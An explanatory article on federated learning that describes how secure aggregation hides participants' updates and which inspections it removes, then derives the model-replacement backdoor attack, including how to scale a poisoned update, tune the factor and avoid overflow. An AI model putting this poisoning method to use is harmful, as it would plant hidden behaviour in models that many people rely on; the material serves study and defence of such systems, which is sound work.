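# Secure aggregation and backdoors in federated learning: what is lost when participants' updates cannot be inspected

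## Federated learning, participant updates and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. The usual example is a phone keyboard. A model that suggests the next word works better if it trains on what people actually type, but few people would want the keyboard's maker to collect their messages. So each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends the maker's server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. Updates can also reveal the text, so many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of many phones' updates. This protects the phones' owners, but it also hides harmful updates. Suppose malware on one phone sends an update that makes the keyboard complete a certain sentence with a brand name of the attacker's choosing. The server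 receives only the sum, so it cannot detect the harmful update or identify the phone that sent it.

Federated learning dates from 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies among Google's uses of it on Android. Apple built its own system for Siri's speech recognition. Groups of hospitals have trained joint models on medical records, and groups of banks have done so on financial data. A participant may therefore be a phone or a whole hospital. The server sends out the shared model and combines the updates that participants return.

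### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some participants at random and sends them the current shared model. Each one goes on training that model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list that gives, for every number in the model, how the error would change if that number grew. Then it moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this, often for one or two passes over its data. Finally it subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with and sends the difference to the server, which adds a fraction of every difference to the shared model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

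G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t)), summed over i = 1, …, m.

G(t) is the shared model in round t, written as a long list of numbers, and G(t+1) is the next round's shared model. L_i is the local model participant i has at the end of the round, so L_i − G(t) is that participant's update. The system has n participants, of which the server selects m for this round. η is the global learning rate, which the server sets to control how far one round can move the shared model. If η equals n/m, the new shared model is the average of the m local models.

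Two set-ups from the same paper illustrate the fraction. In an image task with n = 100, m = 10 and η = 1, each update has a weight of 1/100, and the ten together move the shared model a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models. In a word-prediction task, the participants were 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 in each round and η = 800. Each update then has a weight of about 1/104, and one round moves the shared model nearly all the way to the average. In both cases the rule uses only the sum of the updates, so the server does not need to see any individual update to improve the model.

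Real systems are larger. Daly and colleagues report on a Japanese language model that Google trained for its keyboard over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. About 35.5 million phones were available (charging, on Wi-Fi and with enough battery) at some point in that period, and 8.5 million of them contributed. None of these phones is individually known to the server, and most seldom take part.

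### Why honest updates differ

In federated learning, training examples can't be shuffled across participants to give each a similar mix, as they can across machines in a data centre. Each participant holds a small collection that reflects one person's habits or one hospital's patients, and a model trained on it fits it too closely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that these local models drift away from the shared model and from one another, and are often poor at the general task. Averaging them produces a good model because their peculiarities largely cancel.

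About 94 per cent of the parameters in their word-prediction model belong to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A participant changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text, so a user who writes about football and a user who writes about knitting alter different parts of the model. Rare examples make updates differ even more. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes natural image and text collections as a mixture of a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, such as cars photographed from odd angles or the digit seven in its European form. The few participants who hold examples of a rare kind will send updates that move the model in a direction that almost no other participant's update does.

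This variety is a large part of the reason to use federated learning, since public collections lack the unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that a server should accept even local models that have low accuracy and are far from the shared model. An odd-looking update is weak evidence that its sender means harm, although one could argue that a server may still refuse the most extreme local models.

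### What one update gives away

If an update changes only the embeddings of the words its sender used, it already contains a list of those words. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) shows that an update can reveal much more. Suliman and Leith extracted the next-word model from Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, and trained it on American text messages to simulate the updates a phone would send. The model has a dictionary of 9,502 words, and its last layer holds one number per word, the bias, which raises or lowers that word's score. At each position in the text, the gradient for the bias of word k is p − 1, which is negative, if k is the word that came next, and p, which is positive, if it is not, where p is the probability the model gave to k. Over a whole text, the gradient is always positive for a word that never occurs and usually negative for a word that does,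 because a reasonably good model gives little probability to words that do not fit.

Anyone who has both the shared model and one participant's new model can compare them and see the sign of each entry's change. When a model was trained on only the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries had the sign that indicates a word was in the training text, and they corresponded to the sentence's six words.

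To recover the order of the words, Suliman and Leith used the participant's new model to generate sentences from only the recovered words, always taking the most probable next word. They kept the sentences whose probability had risen most between the shared model and the new one. They tested this on sets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences. Set size and training length had little effect on how well words were recovered, but longer training improved the recovered sentences. Adding small amounts of noise did not protect the text, and noise strong enough to spoil the recovered sentences also ruined the model. The method cannot recover words outside the dictionary, so many names and much slang stay hidden.

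Google's practice has since changed. In 2022 Suliman and Leith reported that Gboard did not use secure aggregation. A Google white paper by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describes how the company added it to the keyboard, together with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit how much a model can depend on any one person. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that all the keyboard's neural next-word models now had a differential privacy guarantee. By September 2026 Google had put a different design into production. As Daly and colleagues describe it, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and only approved programs inside protected hardware (a processor area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read) can decrypt the data.

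For images, the evidence is more divided. The strongest recent result is in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026). The attack needs a network whose first layer connects every neuron to every pixel and sets a neuron's output to zero unless its input is positive. If only one image x in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is the number c, so dividing the first by the second gives the image exactly. Earlier attacks of this type stopped once they had collected all such isolated images. This attack also computes what each recovered image contributed to the update and subtracts it. Some neurons that two images had activated then have only one left, and that image can be recovered and subtracted too. The process repeats until no neuron has exactly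 one image left.

The test network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first. A server that read an update without tampering with the model recovered 99.7 per cent of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7 per cent of a batch of 128 and 17.5 per cent of a batch of 256. A server that first altered the biases of the shared model recovered 98 per cent of a batch of 300. Atypical images were recovered first because they activate neurons that no other image in the batch activates, so the participants with the most unusual data are the most exposed.

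However, the passive results apply only to a network with random starting weights and an update that consists of a single gradient. Participants in most systems take many training steps before sending an update. The paper leaves that case to future work, along with networks that begin with a convolution, as most image models do. On small images of handwritten digits, the passive attack recovered 48 per cent of a batch of 64 but under 2 per cent of a batch of 128.

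Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested networks that companies would realistically deploy and found little leakage. They used the slower, general method: guess an image, compute the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until the two updates match. They favoured the attacker by using one image per update and supplying its correct label. Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, only Swin-T gave a partial picture, with coarse shapes and colours. Two leaked faint traces of overall colour, and the other two gave noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained in the ordinary way. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, became partly readable when its normalisation layers used stored averages. In ordinary training, those layers rescale each signal by statistics of the current image, so the gradient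 depends on the image the attacker is trying to find. In ResNet18, a smaller network, moving the normalisation from before the convolution to after it was enough to make reconstruction fail.

These two results are compatible because they concern different networks and methods. Valadi and colleagues also exclude servers that tamper with the model, attackers who have a generator trained on similar pictures, and data other than images. The evidence therefore doesn't show that updates always reveal data, but a participant would be unwise to assume that they don't. A phone owner can't judge whether the current model leaks data, and attacks are also improving. The best earlier passive attack on a network of the same width as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's recovered only about 65 images. Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model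 to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority found that the local models might expose patient information, and the project was not extended.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output on inputs with a particular feature, called the trigger, while it works normally on all others. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one image classifier labelled cars with racing stripes as birds, and a word predictor completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Nobody has to tamper with the input in these cases, because the owner of a striped car or a user who types that phrase can set off the backdoor without knowing. Other backdoors respond to a special pattern of pixels, so the attacker has to alter the picture as well as corrupt the training.

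An attacker may also aim to sabotage the shared model by making it worse at everything or keeping it from learning at all. Lycklama and colleagues class such attacks as untargeted and regard them as a threat mainly to availability, because the server can observe that accuracy is not improving. The server cannot detect a backdoor this way unless it already knows the trigger and tests for it.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at the time of use to make an intact model misclassify them. Adversarial examples exploit the model's existing boundaries between categories, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. He would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples, but a backdoor in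 the shared model would make every car misread the unaltered advertisement.

Two numbers describe how well an attack worked. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on its intended task. The attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in main-task accuracy would attract attention. For the image backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed backdoor accuracy on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the percentage rests on little evidence. In word prediction, main-task accuracy reaches only about 20 per cent even without an attack, because people's next words are hard to guess. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also use a criterion for success that is generous to the attacker. They count an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy is high for at least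 one round, reasoning that a security hole is dangerous even if someone later closes it.

### Malicious participants and curious servers

How much a malicious participant can do depends on which part of the process it controls. Lycklama and colleagues distinguish between data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker can change the training data on compromised devices, for instance by relabelling striped cars as birds, but the devices still run the prescribed training. In model poisoning, the attacker can send any update it chooses.

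Averaging weakens an update trained on poisoned data, because the update is about the same size as anyone else's and enters the sum with a weight of around one hundredth in the examples above. Later honest updates soon overwrite what is left of it. An attacker who writes the update directly can multiply it to offset the small weight, which is the idea behind model replacement. The attacker can also choose the learning rate, train for longer and change tactics from round to round. In the image task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker with 1 per cent of the participants achieved a backdoor accuracy that data poisoning needed 20 per cent to reach.

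Most federated systems leave the second route open because the server does not verify that participants have trained as instructed. Google's new keyboard system seems to close it, since training now happens on the server's side and a compromised phone can only supply false data. Where phones do send updates, malware can replace the software they run, and an operator with millions of phones cannot rule out that some are compromised.

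The server may itself be the adversary. The standard assumption is a curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. A worse kind also alters the shared model before sending it out, as in the tampering experiment above. Participants want their updates hidden from both kinds. But if a participant is malicious, the server and everyone who uses the shared model would want updates open to inspection, so that the server could look for outliers and exclude their source. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that it therefore makes their attack easier. Hiding updates protects a keyboard user from the company that runs the server, but leaves that user less protected against a stranger who has taken over someone else's phone.

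## How secure aggregation hides each update, and which checks it removes

Many versions of secure aggregation build on a protocol that Google researchers published in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017). They designed it for phones that have slow connections, can reach one another only through the server and often drop out halfway. They also aimed to have each phone transmit no more than about twice the data it would transmit without protection.

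### Masks that cancel

Suppose two participants agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its value before sending it, and the other subtracts the same mask from its own value. Each message then looks random, but the mask disappears when the server adds the two messages. With more participants, every pair agrees on a mask of its own. If the participants stand in a fixed order, participant u sends

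y_u = x_u + Σ(u before v) s_uv − Σ(v before u) s_vu (mod R).

Here x_u is participant u's value and s_uv is the mask it shares with participant v. Participant u adds the masks it shares with participants after it in the order and subtracts those it shares with participants before it. "Mod R" means that numbers wrap round at R, as hours do on a clock, so every result lies between 0 and R − 1. R must be larger than any total that honest values can reach, or the total would wrap round too. A real update can have millions of entries, and each entry gets its own masks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) add in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* that participants must first convert the fractions in their updates into whole numbers, because the masking hides a value perfectly only in whole-number arithmetic mod R.

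Suppose there are three participants and R = 100. In the first case, their values are 4, 6 and 50, so the third is an outlier, and the masks are s12 = 37, s13 = 81 and s23 = 22. In the second case, all three values are 20, and the masks are s12 = 0, s13 = 2 and s23 = 71.

| Participant | First case | Second case | Message in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 37 + 81 = 122 | 20 + 0 + 2 = 22 | 22 |
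| 2 | 6 + 22 − 37 = −9 | 20 + 71 − 0 = 91 | 91 |
| 3 | 50 − 81 − 22 = −53 | 20 − 2 − 71 = −53 | 47 |

The messages add up to 160, which is 60 modulo 100, the correct sum in both cases. But the server cannot tell from 22, 91 and 47 whether one participant sent an outlier or all three sent the same value.

The same holds for every other set of three values that add up to 60 modulo 100. For each set and any choice of s12, exactly one s13 and one s23 produce the messages 22, 91 and 47. There are 10,000 such sets, and each fits the messages with 100 of the million possible combinations of masks. Since all combinations are equally likely, the messages give no evidence for one set over another. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general result as a lemma that, for any number of participants, the masked values look like random numbers except that they have the same sum as the original values. Therefore,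 if a detector that reads only the masked values raises an alarm in 90 per cent of rounds with the values 4, 6 and 50, it also raises one in 90 per cent of rounds with 20, 20 and 20.

### Agreeing on a mask through the server

A mask has to be as long as the update. If each pair of participants exchanged a complete mask, a phone's traffic would grow with the number of participants. In the 2017 protocol, each pair agrees only on a short seed. Both participants then expand it into the mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that always turns the same seed into the same long series of random-looking numbers.

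The seed comes from a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a channel that others can read. Participant u picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, where g is a public element of a group in which recovering a from g^a is infeasible. Participant v likewise picks a secret number b and publishes g^b. Participant u raises g^b to the power a, v raises g^a to the power b, and both get g^(ab). The server passes on g^a and g^b but cannot compute g^(ab) from them. The participants hash g^(ab) to get the seed.

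If the masks were truly random, even unlimited computing power could not tell the two cases in the table apart. Generating them from seeds weakens this guarantee a little, because the proof then covers only feasible amounts of computing and assumes that the key exchange and the generator are as secure as cryptographers believe.

### Dropouts and the second mask

Suppose participant 3 in the first case loses its connection before it sends 47. The server adds 22 and 91 and gets 13 instead of 10, because nothing cancels the masks s13 and s23. The server could ask the other two participants for the seeds of those masks, but one of them might drop out before answering. It would then need another round of requests about that participant, and so on.

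Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with secret sharing, a method of Adi Shamir's from 1979. Before anyone sends an update, each participant splits the secret key behind its masks into n shares, one for each participant. Any t shares are enough to recover the key, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. To make the shares, the participant chooses a polynomial

f(x) = a_0 + a_1·x + … + a_(t−1)·x^(t−1) (mod p),

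where a_0 is the secret, the other coefficients are random and p is a large prime number. Each share is one point on the curve. For t = 2 the curve is a straight line. To share the secret 5 modulo 11, a participant might choose f(x) = 5 + 3x, which gives the shares f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 3. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its value at x = 0, which is 5. Through a single point there is a line for every possible secret.

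With t shares of participant 3's key, the server can recompute both missing masks. They add up to 103, which is 3 modulo 100. The server subtracts 3 from 13 to get the correct sum of 10.

But participant 3 may only have been slow. If its message arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can calculate 47 + 81 + 22 = 150, which is 50 modulo 100, and has the hidden value. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by claiming that a participant had dropped out. Each participant therefore adds a second, private mask, which it makes from a random seed b_u that it shares with nobody. With PRG for the pseudorandom generator, and s_uv now standing for the seed that u and v have agreed on, the full message is

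y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ(u before v) PRG(s_uv) − Σ(v before u) PRG(s_vu) (mod R).

If participant 3's private mask is 30, it sends 77 instead of 47. A server that has recovered the other two masks can remove them to get 80, the sum of the update (50) and the private mask, but it can't infer anything about the update from that sum.

The server must also remove the private masks of participants whose updates arrived, so participants split their private seeds into shares too. For each participant, the server may then ask the others for shares of the private seed if the update arrived, or of the mask key if it did not. An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for the same person.

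### The five steps

Put together, one run of the protocol goes as follows.

1. *Key exchange.* Each participant generates two pairs of keys, one for making masks and one for encrypting messages to other participants. It sends the public halves to the server, which forwards them to everyone.
2. *Secret sharing.* Each participant draws its private seed, splits the seed and its mask key into shares, encrypts every share for the participant who is to hold it, and sends the shares through the server.
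3. *Masked input.* Each participant computes its masks with everyone who completed the second step, adds them to its update together with the private mask, and uploads the result.
4. *Consistency check.* The server announces whose masked updates have arrived. Participants sign this list, and the server passes the signatures round. A participant goes on only if it receives at least t valid signatures on the list it signed.
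5. *Unmasking.* Participants send the server their shares of the private seeds of everyone on the list and of the mask keys of everyone who has dropped out. With t answers the server can rebuild all the remaining masks and subtract them from the total.

If fewer than t participants remain at any step, the run ends without a result.

The consistency check is needed only if the server may cheat. Without it, the server could tell half the participants that participant 3 had delivered and the other half that it had dropped out, and so collect both kinds of share. With the check, the server would need t signatures on each of two different lists. If n_C of the n participants collude with the server, they can sign both lists, but each honest participant signs only one, so there are at most n + n_C signatures. The server therefore cannot get enough signatures if 2t is greater than n + n_C. Against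 a server that cheats alone, a threshold of just over half the participants is enough. If almost a third of the participants may collude with the server, the threshold has to be above two thirds, and the sum then still contains updates from honest participants who make up at least a third of the total.

The signatures work only if participants have a trusted register of one another's signing keys. Without one, a server could invent all the other participants that a phone deals with, collect every share of that phone's secrets and read its update.

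### What hiding costs

With 2^10 (1,024) participants and updates of 2^20 (about a million) 16-bit entries, each participant's traffic is 1.73 times what it would be if updates were sent unmasked. Most of the increase comes from longer entries. A sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, and every masked entry has to be as long as the sum, which alone gives a factor of about 1.63. Keys and shares account for the rest. With 2^14 (16,384) participants and 2^24 (about 17 million) entries, the factor is 1.98. Keys and shares make up a larger part of the traffic when updates are short, so with 2^14 participants and only 2^20 entries, the factor would be 3.62.

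The server's computing time depends mainly on dropouts, because for every participant who drops out, it has to recompute the mask that participant shared with each remaining one. In a test by Bonawitz and colleagues with 1,000 participants and updates of 100,000 entries, the server needed about 5 seconds if nobody dropped out, 3 minutes if 10 per cent did and nearly 7 minutes if 30 per cent did.

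*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's production system at the time, in which 6 to 10 per cent of phones dropped out of an average round. Engineers could switch on secure aggregation for a round. Because the server's work grew with the square of the number of phones, one run of the protocol could cover only hundreds of them. For larger rounds, the system divided the phones into groups of at least k, ran the protocol separately in each group, and added up the group sums without further protection. The server side therefore had access to each group's sum as well as the total for the round.

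### The checks that disappear

A server that receives plain updates can do at least five things that it cannot do with masked ones.

- It can judge a single update: measure how large it is, compare its direction with the others, or test the local model it came from.
- It can name the sender of a suspicious update. When only the sum looks wrong, the server has no more reason to suspect one participant than another.
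- It can exclude an update and use the rest. With secure aggregation, every masked update that arrives in time goes into the sum or the whole run fails. The server cannot compute the sum once with a participant and once without, since the difference would be that participant's update.
- It can combine updates by a rule other than addition. The median of 4, 6 and 50 is 6 and the median of 20, 20 and 20 is 20, but the messages are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can yield the median. The distances between updates are out of reach for the same reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accordingly call median rules incompatible with secure aggregation. This rules out the usual forms of robust aggregation, which limit or discard outliers instead of taking a plain average.
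- It can investigate later. If users report a strange keyboard suggestion months afterwards, a server with stored updates can look for the round and the sender. Stored masked messages are of no use for this unless t participants have kept their shares and agree to hand over both kinds.

Google's 2019 system added up updates in memory and wrote nothing to disk until the sum was complete, so that an intruder in the data centre would find no log of individual updates. An operator who takes this precaution has no individual updates to examine in a later investigation, even with secure aggregation switched off.

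### What the server can still observe

The server can still see the sum, which is sometimes enough to detect an attack. If the server knew that honest values in the example always lie between 0 and 10, a total of 60 from three participants would prove that at least one of them had exceeded 10, but not which one. If honest values could be as high as 50, the same total would not prove that anyone had cheated. How far a backdoor shifts the sum depends on how the attacker builds the update.

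The server also has a list of who took part, because it relays every message. In a group of hospitals, this is a list of names. In Google's system, phones took part anonymously but had to pass Android's remote attestation, a check that the phone and its software are genuine. Because attestation examines the sender, it works whether or not the update is hidden. In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues counted on it for some protection against compromised phones, but acknowledged that it would not stop someone who steers the model with a large number of genuine phones.

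Finally, the server can fully examine the new shared model. Google did not let a model make suggestions to users until it had finished training, and then compared it with the existing model in live trials. Such trials would miss a backdoor unless they happened to include the attacker's target inputs.

### What the protocol proves about false inputs

The security proof of the 2017 protocol covers the privacy of honest participants but not the correctness of the result. Bonawitz and colleagues write that correctness would be much harder to guarantee when some participants cheat. A cheating participant can hand out inconsistent shares, return false shares in the last step, or simply enter a false value.

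Secure aggregation lets a participant submit values far larger than any honest update would contain. If each honest entry lies between 0 and R_U − 1, the modulus has to be at least R = n(R_U − 1) + 1 so that the sum of n entries fits. But the masks work equally well for any value up to R − 1, which is n times the honest maximum. With 1,024 participants, one of them can therefore enter a value as large as the highest possible sum of 1,024 honest entries, and its message will look as random as the others.

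Bonawitz and colleagues discuss this weakness among the open problems of deployment. They expected that a server would notice an obviously malformed sum and could repeat the round with other participants, but conceded that a slightly malformed input, such as double the real values, might be hard to detect. The protocol also does not identify participants who make a run fail, because assigning blame is subtle and often takes several extra rounds of messages. They named zero-knowledge proofs as a possible remedy. With such a proof, a participant can show that its hidden value lies in the right range without revealing anything else about it. With the techniques they considered in 2017, one proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol.

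Even a range check would stop only some false inputs. If honest values can lie anywhere between 0 and 50, a malicious participant who enters 50 passes the check, just like one whose data really give 50. The protocol defines an honest update only by its format, so it accepts a carefully trained backdoor of normal size.

### Is detection provably impossible?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that secure aggregation "provably prevents anyone from auditing participants' data or updates". The 2017 protocol does provably prevent the server from auditing individual updates, provided that fewer than t participants collude with it and the cryptography holds. No feasible test on the messages can then distinguish two sets of updates with the same sum, so the server cannot detect, trace or remove a harmful update by examining what each participant sent.

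However, any t participants hold enough shares to reveal a single update together with the server, so "anyone" is too strong. Honest participants refuse because the protocol forbids it. Designers could write a different protocol in which participants agree to reveal an update when its sender is under suspicion, but that would expose the update of every suspected participant, including honest ones with unusual data.

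The proof also does not cover evidence that a participant supplies in addition to its masked update. *OPA* (2024), a protocol in which each participant sends a single message per round, includes zero-knowledge proofs that let the server reject invalid inputs. Even this would violate a strict guarantee that the server learns only the sum, because the server also learns that each accepted update has passed a test. But the server learns very little from this if every honest update passes. The practical question is how much a test that reveals so little can help detect a backdoor.

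The proof also does not protect an attacker whose update makes the sum look odd. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SAFELearning*, proposed dividing participants into random subgroups that change every time and letting the server check the subgroups' combined models for anomalies. Individual updates stay hidden, but each is combined with fewer others. Zhang and colleagues reported that this greatly reduced backdoor accuracy under common attack strategies without harming main-task accuracy, but an attacker who knows about the subgroups may choose a strategy they did not test.

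Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might detect anomalies without giving up privacy, so they also tested their attack against detectors that can see every update. Their wording is therefore best read as a statement about secure aggregation as it existed in 2018. The 2017 lemma does not prove the much stronger claim that no private protocol can detect a backdoor.

### Adding encrypted updates

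Homomorphic encryption hides individual updates from the server equally well, by a different method. In an additively homomorphic scheme, anyone can combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without decrypting either. Participants encrypt their updates, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the holder of the key decrypts only the total. Liu and colleagues name two common choices: the Paillier scheme, which allows only addition, and CKKS, which also allows more general calculations.

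The privacy of updates depends heavily on who holds the decryption key. If a single party has it, that party can read any update that reaches it, so participants have to trust it not to collude with the server. If many parties each hold part of the key, none can decrypt an update alone, but generating such a key is laborious. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected Paillier-based schemes for phones in 2017 because the schemes needed either a trusted party or this laborious key generation.

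Secure aggregation still adds considerable overhead. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) presents a scheme for small devices that combines a multi-key version of CKKS with masks like those above. Each participant sends one message, and its update stays hidden even if the server colludes with all but two of the participants. A Raspberry Pi 4 can run the scheme, but the message is about twelve times as large as the data it carries. As in the 2017 protocol, the server cannot tell an encrypted outlier from an encrypted ordinary update, so it loses the same checks.

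### Protocols and deployments today

Most work since 2017 has aimed to reduce the computation and communication needed to hide the updates. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) lets each participant share masks with a small random selection of the others instead of with everyone. In the version that assumes the server follows the protocol, each phone does about as much work with a billion participants as it previously did with a thousand. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) removes the large slowdown caused by participants dropping out. Each participant uses one random mask and distributes encoded pieces of it to the others. The participants who remain return sums of these pieces, from which the server reconstructs only the total of the masks. In experiments with up to 200 participants, *LightSecAgg* was 8.5 to 12.7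 times as fast as the 2017 protocol.

The newest designs also remove the waiting. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a participant sends one message whenever it is ready, and a separate committee helps to decrypt the total at the end. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) made the committee's work light enough for 8 million participants, with a proof of under 60 kilobytes that the committee can verify in less than a second. This proof shows that the server added up the contributions correctly, but not that the contributions are honest, and *OPA* lists the lack of input validation as a disadvantage of the original Willow. WillowFold also reduces what the server stores for each participant from 1.5 kilobytes to a 4-byte identifier, so not even a masked contribution remains to be investigated.

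Secure aggregation is in use, though not always for training models. Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* describes how the company combined it with added noise to train Smart Text Selection, the Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents a newer protocol that relies on small committees of phones and gathers usage statistics for SafetyCore, an Android system service. Firefox collects usage statistics through a related technique, according to Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*. Organisations can train their own models with Flower, an open-source framework that implements both the 2017 protocol and its 2020 successor.

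Google's keyboard has since moved to protected hardware. Daly and colleagues explain that the earlier system relied on secure aggregation and Willow because an untrusted server had direct access to whatever phones uploaded. A phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect its software to verify that it masked its updates, but could not verify what the server did afterwards. Computing updates on phones also limited the size of the models and made every round depend on which phones were available. The new system trained an English model in three weeks instead of two months, and used a privacy budget (a measure of how much the model may depend on any one person) a third as large. Its operator still cannot read individual contributions, so any check on them has to be part of the program that runs inside the hardware.

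## How one participant can replace the shared model

Averaging removes most of what a single attacker contributes to the shared model. In model replacement, an attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2018, the attacker compensates by scaling up the update before sending it.

### How averaging dilutes a poisoned update

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train on poisoned data and send the resulting update unchanged. In each batch, the attacker mixes backdoored examples with correctly labelled ones, so the local model learns to label striped cars as birds and all other cars as cars.

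In an example with n = 100 participants and a global learning rate of η = 1, one number in the shared model is 2.00. The attacker's training has moved it to 2.30 in the local model, so the attacker's update for this number is 0.30. The server multiplies every update by η/n, which is 1/100 here, so the attacker shifts the shared value by 0.003, to 2.003 if the honest updates are ignored.

The attacker could try again in later rounds. Each attempt would close a hundredth of the remaining gap, so the attacker would have to take part 69 times to bring the value halfway to 2.30. If the server picks 10 of the 100 participants per round, 69 turns take about 690 rounds, and honest updates can pull the value back in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found this method very slow, and the backdoor quickly faded from the shared model. They used the method as the baseline for their own attack.

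### Solving the averaging rule for the attacker's update

Suppose the attacker has trained a model X that contains the backdoor and otherwise works well, and wants the next shared model to be X. Putting X in the place of G(t+1) in the averaging rule gives

X = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t)), summed over i = 1, …, m.

Let the attacker be participant m, so that the other m − 1 local models come from honest participants. Solving for the attacker's update gives

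L_m − G(t) = (n/η)·(X − G(t)) − Σ (L_i − G(t)), summed over i = 1, …, m − 1.

The last term is the sum of the honest updates, which the attacker does not know. Late in training, however, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data, and these roughly cancel. The attacker can therefore treat the sum as zero and send

L_m − G(t) ≈ γ·(X − G(t)), where γ = n/η.

In the example, γ is 100, so the attacker sends 30 instead of 0.30. The server adds 30/100 to 2.00 and gets 2.30, the attacker's value.

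The attacker has to multiply the difference between the local and shared models, not the local model itself. Multiplying the local value of 2.30 by 100 would give 230 and an update of 228, and the server would compute a new shared value of 4.28.

The attack can still work if the honest updates do not cancel. Inserting the attacker's update into the averaging rule gives a new shared model of X + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t)), where the sum is over the honest participants. This is the attacker's model plus the step that the honest participants would have caused anyway. If the nine honest updates in the example add up to 0.5, the new value is 2.305 instead of 2.30. The approximation matters only when the honest step is large enough to disturb the backdoor.

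How well honest participants' updates cancel varies between set-ups. In the experiments in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), which used a pattern of altered pixels in images as the trigger, they did not cancel during training. The researchers therefore tuned the scaling factor between 1 and the number of participants instead of using the full factor. They needed a larger factor when participants' data were more alike.

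Replacing the whole shared model with X need not damage the main task, because X also performs well on it. The attacker starts from the current shared model and trains on batches that still include correctly labelled examples. In the procedure of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker also lowers the learning rate during training and stops as soon as the error on the backdoor examples falls below a set limit. X therefore keeps most of what the shared model has learned from everyone else.

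An attacker who does not know n and η can find γ by sending an update with a small factor, testing the next shared model for the backdoor, and raising the factor in a later round. The factor does not have to be exact. In a word-prediction test where n/η was 100, a factor of 100 gave a backdoor accuracy of 100 per cent, and smaller factors also gave high accuracy. Factors well above 100 did not ruin the shared model's accuracy. In the one-number example, a factor of 50 would give 2.15 and a factor of 200 would give 2.60. This tolerance is plausible because a word predictor shows the attacker's word as soon as it scores higher than every other word, which can happen before the model reaches X.

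### Whether secure aggregation gets in the way

The derivation uses only the sum of the updates, which is exactly what secure aggregation delivers. The 2017 protocol does not limit the size of each update. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences between participants' data affect such attacks, nevertheless describes scaling as difficult in practice because of privacy mechanisms, and cites this protocol as one of them. That is right for differential privacy, which does limit the size of each update.

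Secure aggregation does have a modulus R, beyond which numbers wrap round. Suppose R leaves just enough room for the sum of ten honest entries of the largest permitted size. If an attacker multiplies an update by 100, any entry that was more than about a tenth of the permitted maximum will wrap round and become meaningless. But the attacker knows R and can avoid this by choosing a smaller factor or keeping the largest entries of X close to those of the shared model. In a system where η = n/m, the factor is only m, and even an entry of the maximum size fits if the honest entries roughly cancel.

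### What happened in the experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the attack in the two set-ups described earlier. One was image classification on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where n/η is 100. The other was word prediction for Reddit users, where n/η is about 104.

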